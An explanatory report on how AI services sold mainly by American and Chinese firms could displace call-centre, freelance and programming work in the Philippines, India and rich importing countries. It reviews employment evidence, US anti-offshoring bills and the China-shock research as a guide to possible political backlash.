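# Could AI that replaces other countries' service workers strain alliances and fuel a political backlash?

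## How can AI from one country replace service jobs in another?

AI services are work or software that AI models deliver over the internet. Companies sell them by subscription, by usage or as part of another product, and buyers can be anywhere with an internet connection. Most of these services rely on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to write, converse, translate and produce computer code. Call-centre agents, clerks, translators and programmers do the same kinds of work, and millions of them do it for clients in another country. A few countries, chiefly the United States and China, are AI exporters, meaning that their companies sell AI services abroad. Most other countries buy these services, compete with them for clients, or do both.

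The obvious precedent is the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured imports from the 1990s to about 2011, which caused job losses in exposed places. A political backlash against openness followed in several countries and appeared in votes, party platforms and laws. AI services that replace office workers could provoke a similar backlash. If the sellers are American or Chinese, the anger could also affect trade relations, alliances and efforts to agree on common rules for AI.

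### How services cross borders

Trade in services is harder to see than trade in goods because nothing passes through a port. When a Japanese tourist pays for a hotel in Rome, Italy exports a service. When a Brazilian company pays for American software, Brazil imports one. The World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services sorts this trade by who or what moves. The customer may travel, the worker may travel, the company may open a foreign branch, or the service itself may cross the border while everyone stays home.

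Service offshoring depends on that last arrangement. A company moves office or support work to workers in another country, who deliver it remotely, so it needs cheap telecommunications. Laurent Junique, who runs the outsourcing company TDCX, says that "the real revolution was around telecommunications". *Call center employees in the Philippines aren't worried about AI* (Lim, 2025) reports that in the early 2000s the cost of a call from the United States to the Philippines or India fell far enough to make offshoring feasible, and large firms such as Accenture opened centres in the Philippines. Junique is only one executive, and low wages and widespread English surely helped too.

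A customer in Ohio calls her broadband company about a fault, and the network routes the call to an agent in Makati City, in Metro Manila, who opens her account on the company's system and fixes the problem. The American company pays a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm to run the call centre. The BPO firm pays its agents in pesos, and the Philippines records an export.

India and the Philippines are the largest service exporters in this industry, meaning that they earn foreign income from services their workers perform for clients abroad. AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, counted 1.8 million workers in the Philippine industry in 2024, using the broader category IT-BPM from Philippine statistics. They brought in $38 billion, equal to 8.2% of GDP and about 64% of the country's services exports. Only remittances from Filipinos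 abroad earn more foreign currency. AMRO also estimates that the Philippines has 16 to 18% of the industry's worldwide employment, which implies ten or eleven million jobs in total.

AI services travel over the same cheap lines. When the broadband company uses a model to answer its calls, the model replaces the agent and can run on a server in Virginia as easily as in Manila.

### Who sells AI services

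Two of the biggest AI sellers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both in San Francisco. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in that same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A few weeks before that report, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $50 billion, well below earlier reports.

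Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, close to what the whole Philippine IT-BPM industry earned in 2024. The comparison is loose because Anthropic sells much more than customer service, but it gives a sense of how few workers an AI company needs to bring in so much revenue. Anthropic spent more than half of the money on computing power.

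That computing power is even more concentrated. It comes from clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes also cites a 2024 count of cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which large cloud companies rent out computing. Only 39 countries had a public cloud region, and only 30 had one that offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

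When customers buy a model through a reseller, the reseller is often American too. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply much of its computing power and resell its models through their cloud services. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news flash on Anthropic's listing papers, reported that about 47% of 2025 sales went through such partners. About a third of that year's revenue, or roughly $1.5 billion, came from outside the United States. If that one-third share held in 2026, foreign sales for the first nine months would be about $11 billion. Companies seldom publish the split between domestic and foreign sales, so the size of AI exports is uncertain.

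Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese laboratories, compete by publishing open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. Sacra notes that American computing firms already run Moonshot's Kimi K3 for American customers. A buyer can therefore use a Chinese model and pay nothing to China. It can also be hard to say which country an AI service comes from, because the model, the computers and the company that bills the customer may each be from a different one.

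AI revenue from abroad adds to the United States' existing strength in services trade. The country exported $1,237.9 billion of services in 2025 and imported $910.2 billion, according to revised official figures in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026). The surplus of $327.7 billion was three and a half times that of 1999. In goods, the United States bought about $1,260 billion more than it sold in 2025. BEA's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026) gave a first estimate that services exports grew by about $82 billion that year, with the largest gains in business services, charges for the use of intellectual property, and finance. These accounts have no main category for AI, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion would be about a tenth of one per cent of services exports. But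 if another government retaliates against American tariffs on its goods, the United States has the most to lose in services.

### The lost-export route

AI from one country can take service jobs in another by two routes. In the first, foreign clients replace a country's workers with AI, and the country loses export income. The figures below are illustrative, with the assumptions stated so readers can change them.

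Philippine contact centres earned about $20,000 per worker in 2024, based on AMRO's figures. A Manila call centre with 1,000 agents, all working for one American client, would therefore earn about $20 million a year. If the client replaced half the agents with an American AI model, the Philippines would lose about $10 million a year in export income.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's cheaper current model, Sonnet 5.5, costs $2 per million tokens that it reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Sacra. Because the model rereads its instructions and the conversation each time it replies, it might read 80,000 tokens per call and write 2,000, which would cost 18 cents. If an agent handles 50 calls a day, 240 days a year, using the model for those 12,000 calls would cost the client $2,160 a year, or about $1.1 million for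 all 500 agents. Speech software, telephone lines and supervision could multiply that several times over, but the client has reason to switch as long as the total stays under $10 million.

All of that money passes from one American company to another. The Philippines imports nothing, so its government has no product to tax or turn away. The US trade balance improves by $10 million because American service imports have fallen, even though the AI company has exported nothing. The Philippines loses slightly less than $10 million, since part of that money would have left again as profit for foreign owners or payment for imported equipment. The saving goes to the client, its shareholders and perhaps its customers, nearly all of them outside the Philippines.

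If foreign clients did the same across every Philippine contact centre, the country would lose nearly $16 billion a year, about 3.4% of GDP, and some 800,000 people would need other work. This is a calculation from 2024 figures, not a forecast. Employment data would be needed to tell how much of it has begun to happen.

In a milder version, the BPO firm may buy the model itself, keep the contract and serve the client with 500 agents. Lim found Philippine centres already using software that listens to calls and finds information for agents. If the BPO firm buys the model, the Philippines has an import bill of about a million dollars but keeps the export income, at least until the client notices that its supplier's costs have fallen and asks for a lower price. The jobs are still lost, but a local firm makes the cuts.

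### The import route

In the second route, employers or customers replace local workers with AI from abroad. For example, a German insurer might replace its 500 claims handlers with an American model. If each handler costs the company $80,000 a year in pay and social contributions, the total is $40 million a year.

Claims involve long files, so the insurer might choose Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model for more complex professional work, which costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If a handler closes 3,000 claims a year, and the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 for each claim, the insurer would pay $2.40 a claim, $7,200 for one handler's annual workload and $3.6 million for the work of all 500 handlers.

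Germany thus loses $40 million in wages and contributions and pays $3.6 million for imports. The other $36.4 million, less what the insurer spends on staff to install and check the system, stays in the country as profit for the insurer, lower premiums for policyholders or higher pay for the remaining staff. If the former claims handlers soon find comparable work, Germany as a whole comes out ahead. If they do not, 500 people are out of work and the treasury collects less in payroll contributions, while the gains are spread among people who may not be aware of them.

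The import bill for any given task will probably shrink. Gomes cites estimates by Epoch AI that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But companies respond by giving models longer and more complicated work, so total spending can rise as prices fall. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on German servers, it might pay nothing to a foreign AI company, but the 500 jobs would still be lost.

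### Why the route matters for blame and policy

The dismissed agent in Manila and the dismissed claims handler in Cologne both lost their jobs to the same kind of AI, but they would place the blame differently. The agent's job depended on a foreign company, which ended it. German managers decided to end the claims handler's job, and she may never have heard of the American company that supplied the model. She can blame the insurer, the government, the technology or the Americans, and German politicians can encourage any of these. Workers in Manila can more easily blame a foreign company, though it has no product in the shops or factory to picket.

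Germany has more options when it comes to policy. Its government could tax the insurer's purchase, forbid the insurer to send customers' data abroad, require a human decision on every claim or make dismissals more expensive. A tax on a $3.6 million bill would be a weak deterrent when $40 million in wages is at stake. Insurers that want lower costs and German businesses that already rely on the model would resist any restriction, which would also give Washington a specific measure to object to.

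The Philippine government has no such power over the transaction itself, because an American company is buying from another American company in the United States. In protest, it could tax other American services that Filipinos use, but this would not bring back any contracts. Its remaining options are mostly domestic. AMRO recommends retraining, better broadband, lower utility costs and looser limits on foreign ownership to attract more specialized work. The government might also ask client countries for help, but it would have little bargaining power.

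A country can lose jobs through both routes at once. An Indian software firm may lose American clients to AI in the same month that an Indian bank replaces its own clerks with an American model. The import route is more like the China shock, because a foreign product replaces local work inside the country, and governments can tax or restrict that product. The lost-export route may do more concentrated damage to a poorer country and leave its government with almost nothing to restrict.

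### The argument in six steps

The claim that all this will strain alliances and fuel a backlash is really a chain of separate claims:

1. Foreign AI costs a country's service workers their jobs, in numbers large enough to notice. This fails if AI mostly helps workers do more, or if new work absorbs them quickly.
2. Voters react. They may not, if the losses are slow and spread thinly across cities.
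3. They blame foreigners. They might blame their employer, their own government or the technology itself.
4. Governments tax or restrict foreign AI. Some will find that their own companies need it too much, and on the lost-export route there may be nothing to tax.
5. The AI exporter retaliates, and alliances suffer. A powerful exporter might instead win a quiet concession, or allies might keep a trade quarrel apart from defence.
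6. Cooperation on AI rules suffers. Officials could go on working together on safety while their trade ministries fight.

Each step can fail even when all the earlier ones hold. If every step had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen only about half the time. At 70% a step, it would happen about 12% of the time. These percentages are only examples, and the steps need not happen in order. A government may restrict foreign AI for security or privacy reasons before anyone has lost a job, in which case the dispute starts at the fourth step.

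## Is AI already taking service work from other countries?

AI has already taken some online freelance work from poorer countries, and it has probably slowed the hiring of junior programmers. Philippine call centres are still adding workers, although many people expected them to shrink first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone", but the outsourcing industry has kept growing (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

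### Exposure, hiring and layoffs

Many alarming figures about AI and jobs measure exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found that 86% of customer service representatives' tasks have high potential for automation (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). The World Bank estimated that routine work open to automation makes up more than 40% of employment in the Philippines (reported in Manila Bulletin, 2025, *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success*). Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed.

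These figures measure exposure to AI, not job losses, and an exposed worker may simply get more done in a day. The ILO (the United Nations labour agency) and the World Bank compared 135 countries and concluded that developing countries may feel the disruption before the productivity gains, but this too describes a risk rather than measured job losses.

Employers who need fewer people often start by leaving vacancies unfilled. Suppose 30% of a call centre's agents leave for other jobs every year. If managers replace only a third of them, the workforce shrinks by a fifth in a year without any dismissals, and the decline would not appear in layoff counts. The losses fall on applicants who never get an offer and may never learn that AI was the reason.

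### Online freelancers

The clearest evidence for the lost-export route comes from an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for single tasks, such as translating a leaflet or building a web page. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) examined the marketplace's records from January 2022 to December 2024, which cover nearly a year before ChatGPT's release and two years after. Most of the demand comes from the United States, Australia and Britain, and most of the workers are in developing countries, especially in South Asia. About 91% of transactions cross a border.

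Betai and Chen first asked one of OpenAI's GPT models to rate how well generative AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills on the platform. It compared AI working with minimal human help to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged 100 ratings for each skill. Writing, programming and English translation scored above 0.9, while fashion modelling scored 0.19. Some ratings look odd, such as only 0.28 for COBOL, an old programming language.

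They then compared how demand for high-scoring and low-scoring skills changed after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that demand for the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. If contracts for proofreading fall after the release and contracts for soldering do not, AI is the likely reason.

The results are in logarithms, and the conversion to percentages matters here because Betai and Chen give two different figures for the fall in the value of work, 43% and 53%. Their coefficient for value is −0.820. To get the effect at a given exposure, multiply the coefficient by the exposure score and convert the logarithm back:

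percentage change = (e^(coefficient × exposure) − 1) × 100

At the paper's stated average exposure of 0.65, the product is −0.533 in logarithms, which converts to a fall of 41%. The 53% looks like the same number read directly as a percentage, a shortcut that works for small changes but overstates large falls. An average exposure of 0.69 would give falls of 43% in value and 34% in the number of contracts, matching the paper's summary, so the 43% is close to right.

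Contracts to workers in developing countries fell by about a third at average exposure to AI, but Betai and Chen found no effect on workers in developed countries. They do not establish why the two groups differ. Perhaps clients send the simplest and most clearly specified tasks to low-wage countries, and those tasks are the easiest to give to a chatbot.

The one-third figure compares an average skill with a hypothetical skill that AI cannot do at all. Among real skills, writing scored 0.905 and genealogy 0.308, and the same formula implies that contracts for writing fell about 30% relative to those for genealogy. Some clients may have spent their savings on other freelance work, in which case the marketplace as a whole lost less than these percentages suggest.

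The number of active workers fell by 35%. Those who still found work had 37% fewer contracts each, but the average contract was worth 41% more, so their total earnings did not change significantly. The top 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Workers who lost business tended to move to related skills, which were often just as exposed to AI.

Other studies of freelance platforms have found similar results. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, summarizes research showing that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could do fell by 21% relative to jobs that needed more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing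 and translation fell most for short jobs. Experienced machine-learning programmers gained work, while novices in the field lost it.

Freelance platforms probably react to AI as fast as any service market can. A client who hires a translator for one afternoon can try a chatbot the next day, while a bank that hires 1,000 agents in Manila has to wait for its contract to end, protect customer accounts and could lose a lot if the replacement fails. But Betai and Chen's data stop at the end of 2024, and AI agents can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

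### Call centres in the Philippines

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that if AI were displacing office workers at scale, the damage would appear first in the Philippines and India, and he sees none there. His figures, reported by Rogelberg, come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), the industry's main lobby. Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. Unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, and in India from around 7% to 6%.

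The 2 million figure appears to cover the whole IT-BPM industry. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, puts that industry at about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion of revenue in 2025 in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment rose both across the industry and in contact centres and related business services, which added roughly 60,000 workers that year to reach 1.68 million, a number that also appears in Quiambao's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026).

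Slok attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal. He thinks companies buy more customer service when it gets cheaper. But almost seven of the ten years he covers passed before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have driven most of the rise.

The paradox also depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In a 2025 study, which Punongbayan cites, an AI assistant raised the number of problems that support agents solved per hour by 15%. A centre with the same number of calls would need about 13% fewer agents. To keep them all, it would need 15% more calls from its clients. Some clients might send more calls by adding languages or by offering telephone support where they had only offered email. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that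 AI may also make it easier to hire across borders by removing language barriers. Still, people call their broadband company when their connection fails, and few will call more often because calls have become cheaper to answer.

The unemployment rates are weak evidence on whether AI is taking service work. Pandemic closures had pushed up unemployment in 2021, so Slok's comparison starts from a high rate. The IT-BPM industry also employs less than 4% of Filipino workers. If AI eliminated a tenth of its jobs and none of those 190,000 people found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. A good harvest or a busy tourist season could create enough jobs to hide that increase.

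Most people in poorer countries cannot afford to stay unemployed for long, and a dismissed agent who drives a motorcycle taxi or sells food from home counts as employed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy that imports AI and has many informal workers, who work without legal protection or social insurance. In the model, the informal sector absorbs some of the formal workers AI replaces, but if AI makes formal workers more useful, cheaper AI expands formal employment. The model uses Latin American data, so it doesn't forecast what will happen in Manila, but it shows how a country could lose many good jobs while its unemployment rate barely moved.

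Growth within the industry is a better test. In July 2026 IBPAP cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). The low end is 50,000 below employment in 2025. In 2023 revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2%. The figures for 2025 are 5% and 4.4%, and the forecast for 2026 is 5.3% and 3.6%.

If BPO firms were using AI to serve the same clients with fewer people, revenue would grow faster than employment. The gap between the two growth rates was 1.0 percentage point in 2023, 0.6 in 2025 and 1.7 in the forecast for 2026, so there was no steady trend before this year. If clients were leaving, growth in both would slow, and both rates did fall by nearly half between 2023 and 2025. But weaker demand in the United States, home to about three-quarters of the clients, would have the same effect on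 these totals.

Punongbayan suspects that the lower target partly corrects an unrealistic one. To reach 2.5 million jobs by 2028, the industry would have needed to grow by about 9.6% a year from 2025. He puts its 2025 growth at 3.7%, somewhat below the rate reported in Nearshore Americas. The industry is still attracting investment. Concentrix, one of the largest customer-service companies, has announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare says it may double its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

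Philippine layoffs are harder to see than American ones. Employers may legally put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Labour unions told Nearshore Americas that thousands of outsourcing workers are on floating status. The American company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 agents, and former employees told the labour department that Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. Nobody has shown that AI was the reason, and a client may also leave for a cheaper human supplier.

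For the World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) interviewed 40 exporters of digital services, 20 workers and 15 officials and other stakeholders in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. Two-thirds of the Philippine firms said they were using AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of their jobs change. Firms described displacement as modest, and it fell mainly on junior and lower-skilled workers. These answers may be optimistic, because IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association, helped to arrange the data collection, and managers have reasons to reassure both their staff and their clients.

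### Programmers in India

India's outsourcing industry does more software work than the Philippine one, and the workforce at its top companies has almost stopped growing. The country's top IT companies added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands in the same period a year earlier, according to *AI冲击亚洲外包产业* (Huang, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). The companies may still have hired many people to replace those who left. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of them, cut 12,000 jobs in 2025, the biggest round of layoffs in its history. In April 2026 the American software company Oracle cut another 12,000 in India while it increased its spending on AI.

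Employers in India make strong claims about AI. The head of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital said that one person can now do contract review and drafting that used to take 30 people. Mukund Jha said that two to three million Indian IT workers are at great risk, though his company, Emergent Labs, sells tools for building software with AI and stands to benefit if people believe him.

The timing of the Indian slowdown does not show what caused it, because technology companies everywhere hired less after 2022. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, tried to separate the effect of AI from the wider hiring slump. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code with GitHub when it began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works for Microsoft's research arm.

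Companies that bought Copilot early were already hiring faster than others, so simply comparing companies with and without it would mislead. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of companies' GitHub contract reviews. Lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers already meet for these reviews, so they are a convenient time to buy something new. GitHub and its customers had set the schedule before Copilot existed, so whether a company's review came early or late was close to chance.

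A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for a review. It also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Only some of the reviewed companies bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they made 29% fewer technical hires per quarter, though the plausible range runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones showed no detectable fall. Departures did not rise, so the companies adjusted by hiring less rather than laying off more people.

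Raymond and Dillon compared hiring in India with hiring in the home country for 4,509 companies that already had staff in India. In the year after a contract review, technical hiring fell by about 6% in India and 3% at home. The Indian estimate has a standard error of 0.189 on a log scale, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% fall to a 36% rise. The study therefore cannot show whether AI hurts Indian programmers more than American or European ones. It also does not support the more hopeful theory that AI draws jobs to India by helping teams there work with distant headquarters.

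These results cover the multinationals' own employees and may not carry over to Tata or Infosys, which sell programming to other companies. The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered programmers' questions. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring at these companies from 2022 to 2024, depending on how many buyers cut hiring as much as those that bought it because of a review. The rest had other causes, such as higher interest rates or a correction after overhiring during the pandemic.

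### American bills against offshoring

Washington may also be discouraging companies from hiring abroad. The trade press sometimes confuses two bills in Congress, which work quite differently.

Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025. The bill, which contains no tax, would require employers with at least 50 call-centre workers to tell the Labor Department 120 days before moving 30% or more of a centre's call volume abroad. The department would then put the employer on a public list for up to five years, and listed employers could not receive federal grants or guaranteed loans. Call-centre work on federal contracts would have to take place in the United States.

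Those penalties apply to companies that move work, so a centre that has been in Manila for 15 years would not trigger them, but the bill's disclosure rules would still cover it. Agents abroad would have to say where they are at the start of a call and offer to transfer the caller to someone in the United States. A company that answers with AI would have to disclose that and make the same offer. PolicySoup's page on the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists the Senate bill as still in committee.

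Senator Bernie Moreno's bill, the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act, would impose a 25% tax on payments that American companies make to foreign persons for services that benefit consumers in the United States. Companies could no longer deduct those payments from their taxable profit, and the revenue would pay for retraining and apprenticeships. A senator blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025). A separate immigration bill, with no tax in it, is also called the HIRE Act, according to the accounting firm EisnerAmper.

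The HIRE Act's outsourcing tax could speed up the replacement that Philippine workers fear. An American company that pays $20,000 a year for an agent in Manila can deduct that cost at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, so the agent costs it $15,800 after tax. Under the HIRE Act, the company would pay $25,000 with no deduction, or 58% more. If it bought an American AI service instead, it would avoid the outsourcing tax and keep the deduction. Some of the work might go to American agents, as the bill intends, but AI would be cheaper for many calls.

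In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees American telephone and cable companies, began to consider rules to bring their call centres back to the United States. The FCC (2026) asked for comment on whether call takers should have to be proficient in American Standard English. It also asked whether to limit the share of customer calls that a provider may handle abroad, and whether 30% would be an appropriate limit, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Wants Your Cable Guy Back Home*. *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes new duties for companies that use offshore centres, intended to move the work to the United States.

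Punongbayan thinks the mere prospect of such rules could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines, and he wants researchers to study that effect separately from automation. Betai and Chen's data stop seven months before the first of these bills, so the bills cannot explain the losses on the freelance platform. They also cannot explain much of the slowdown in Philippine hiring between 2023 and 2025. They could well have contributed to the weak forecast for 2026 and 2027.

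### Reactions in Manila and New Delhi

So far, the governments of the two main service exporters have protested against American restrictions on outsourcing rather than American AI. In June 2026 both were preparing to resist the proposed curbs, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). The Manila Bulletin's editorial *Protect IT-BPM's global edge* (2026) backed the Philippine government's objections. The United States is therefore in a dispute over service jobs with the Philippines, a treaty ally, but the dispute began with Washington's effort to protect American workers.

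In India the argument has centred on visas. In October 2026 the US government suspended certain technology companies from filing applications that lead to permanent residence for foreign workers. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, warned that limits on temporary visas and outsourcing could follow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports* (2026). Visa limits need not reduce offshoring, because an engineer who cannot move to Texas may be given the same work in Bengaluru by her employer.

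Some in the Indian industry think the visa dispute is a distraction. In *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls*, Nambiar (2026) argues that the link between revenue and headcount is weakening, so India should own more of the products and system designs it works on. He puts AI-era competition ahead of American policy and calls for action from Indian companies and officials.

Some Filipino service workers fear that AI will take their jobs. A call-centre agent told CNA that if an AI assistant solves the customer's problem, the call is never transferred to a person and the agent has no work. In *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026), business process outsourcing (BPO) workers in Davao City say AI helps them reply faster and improve their grammar, but they fear it will replace them. In a 2025 survey by the recruitment site Jobstreet, 41% of Filipino respondents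 worried about AI's effect on their careers. Unions are campaigning on a narrower issue. They want a Magna Carta for BPO Workers that would end the use of floating status when foreign clients cancel contracts. The proposal targets employers and a Philippine labour rule from 1974.

### Jobs in rich countries that buy AI

There is less evidence for the import route, particularly for allied countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada. Most of the data come from the United States, where employers buy their AI from domestic companies, but these data can still show how AI affects office jobs in a rich economy.

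For software, Raymond and Dillon come closest to a direct test. The companies they study have headquarters in Europe and the Americas, and a European company that buys Copilot is importing an AI service from the United States. They combine the two regions, so we can't tell whether European programmers fared better or worse than American ones. Across the whole group, junior hiring fell most in roles that mostly involve writing code. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into these roles, and the estimates imply that adoption cut the share to 52%.

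American payroll data show a similar pattern outside software. A Stanford study from August 2026, which Punongbayan describes, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind employment of their peers in other jobs, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The researchers describe the finding as early and do not claim that AI caused it. In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. The two results are compatible, since a drop in hiring of young workers can be too small to show up in national totals.

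Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer support jobs, adding, "I need less heads." Salesforce also sells AI for customer service, so announcing the cuts helps advertise its product. Such announcements don't show how many support workers AI has displaced across a country, or whether a company cut jobs at home or abroad.

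Translation looks more vulnerable. English translation scored above 0.9 on Betai and Chen's measure of exposure, and Teutloff and colleagues found falling demand for it on a freelance platform. Betai and Chen found no overall effect on freelancers in developed countries, but that result combines all skills and could hide losses among translators. Many translators in Europe are self-employed, so when an agency sends them fewer documents or pays them only to correct a machine's draft, they lose income but no employer records a layoff.

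The change at large companies is also gradual and easy to miss. The average company in Raymond and Dillon's sample has 823 technical workers. If its hiring falls by 7.6%, as hiring did after a contract review, it will employ about 16 fewer of them after a year, or roughly 2%.

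## What did the China shock do to jobs and towns?

The backlash that followed the China shock is the main reason to expect one against foreign AI, so it matters how many people lost work, where they lived and how long the damage lasted. American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars, while American exports to China reached only $57 billion. Over roughly the same years, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. These figures come from *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013), the paper that started most of the later research.

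David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that when a factory closed, most of the damage stayed nearby. Economists had expected the losses to spread thinly. If a furniture factory in North Hickory, North Carolina, closed, they thought its workers would change industry or move away, and the extra competition for jobs would slightly lower the pay of similar workers as far off as Houston.

### Measuring a town's exposure

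They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. For each zone they calculated import exposure, a measure of how much its industries faced rising Chinese imports:

exposure of zone i = sum over all industries j of (L_ij ÷ L_j) × (ΔM_j ÷ L_i)

L_ij is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j at the start of the period, and L_j is the industry's nationwide employment. ΔM_j is the growth in American imports of that industry's goods from China, and L_i is the number of workers in the zone across all industries. Each zone is assigned a share of each industry's new imports equal to its share of that industry's jobs. Adding these amounts across industries and dividing by the zone's workers gives a figure in dollars per worker.

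Two invented zones, Oakdale and Rivermouth, each have 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 work in factories. All of Oakdale's factory workers make furniture. In Rivermouth, 1,000 make furniture and 9,000 make aircraft parts. Nationally, furniture employs 500,000 people and aircraft parts 450,000. Over ten years, imports from China grow by $10 billion for furniture and $0.5 billion for aircraft parts.

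Oakdale has 2% of the country's furniture jobs, so its share of the new furniture imports is $200 million, or $2,000 per worker. Rivermouth has 0.2% of the furniture jobs and 2% of the jobs in aircraft parts, so its share is $20 million of furniture and $10 million of aircraft parts, or $300 per worker. The two zones have equally large factory workforces, but Oakdale is almost seven times as exposed because of what it makes. The real zones' exposure also depended on what they made, and the size of the manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the differences.

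The measure estimates how much competition Oakdale's factories faced from Chinese sofas in shops all over the country, whether or not any of those sofas were delivered to Oakdale.

### Why other countries' imports matter

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of something. In a housing boom, people buy more furniture from both Chinese and American factories. Imports and Oakdale's jobs may then grow together, and a simple comparison would make Chinese competition look harmless.

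Autor and colleagues therefore looked at Chinese sales to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If sales of Chinese furniture also surged in Denmark and Japan, the cause was more likely in China, where market reforms and foreign technology were making factories far more productive. The researchers predicted each zone's exposure from those sales and the zone's industries ten years earlier, then used only the part of its actual exposure that the prediction explained, a method called instrumental variables. Without this method, the estimated effect on factory jobs was less than a third as large.

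The method would still give a misleading estimate if demand rose in all the rich countries at once, as it did for computers and, during the housing booms of the 2000s, for building materials. Excluding computers made the estimated effect larger, and excluding steel, glass and cement barely changed it. Autor, Dorn and Hanson also checked the 1970s and 1980s and found no clear sign that the zones later hit by Chinese imports were already losing factory jobs faster than others.

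### Lost work and lower pay

For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of a zone's working-age population employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points relative to other zones. Suppose Oakdale and Rivermouth each have 150,000 people of working age. Oakdale's exposure is $1,700 per worker higher, so it would end the decade with about 1,500 fewer factory jobs than Rivermouth, or 15% of its factory workforce.

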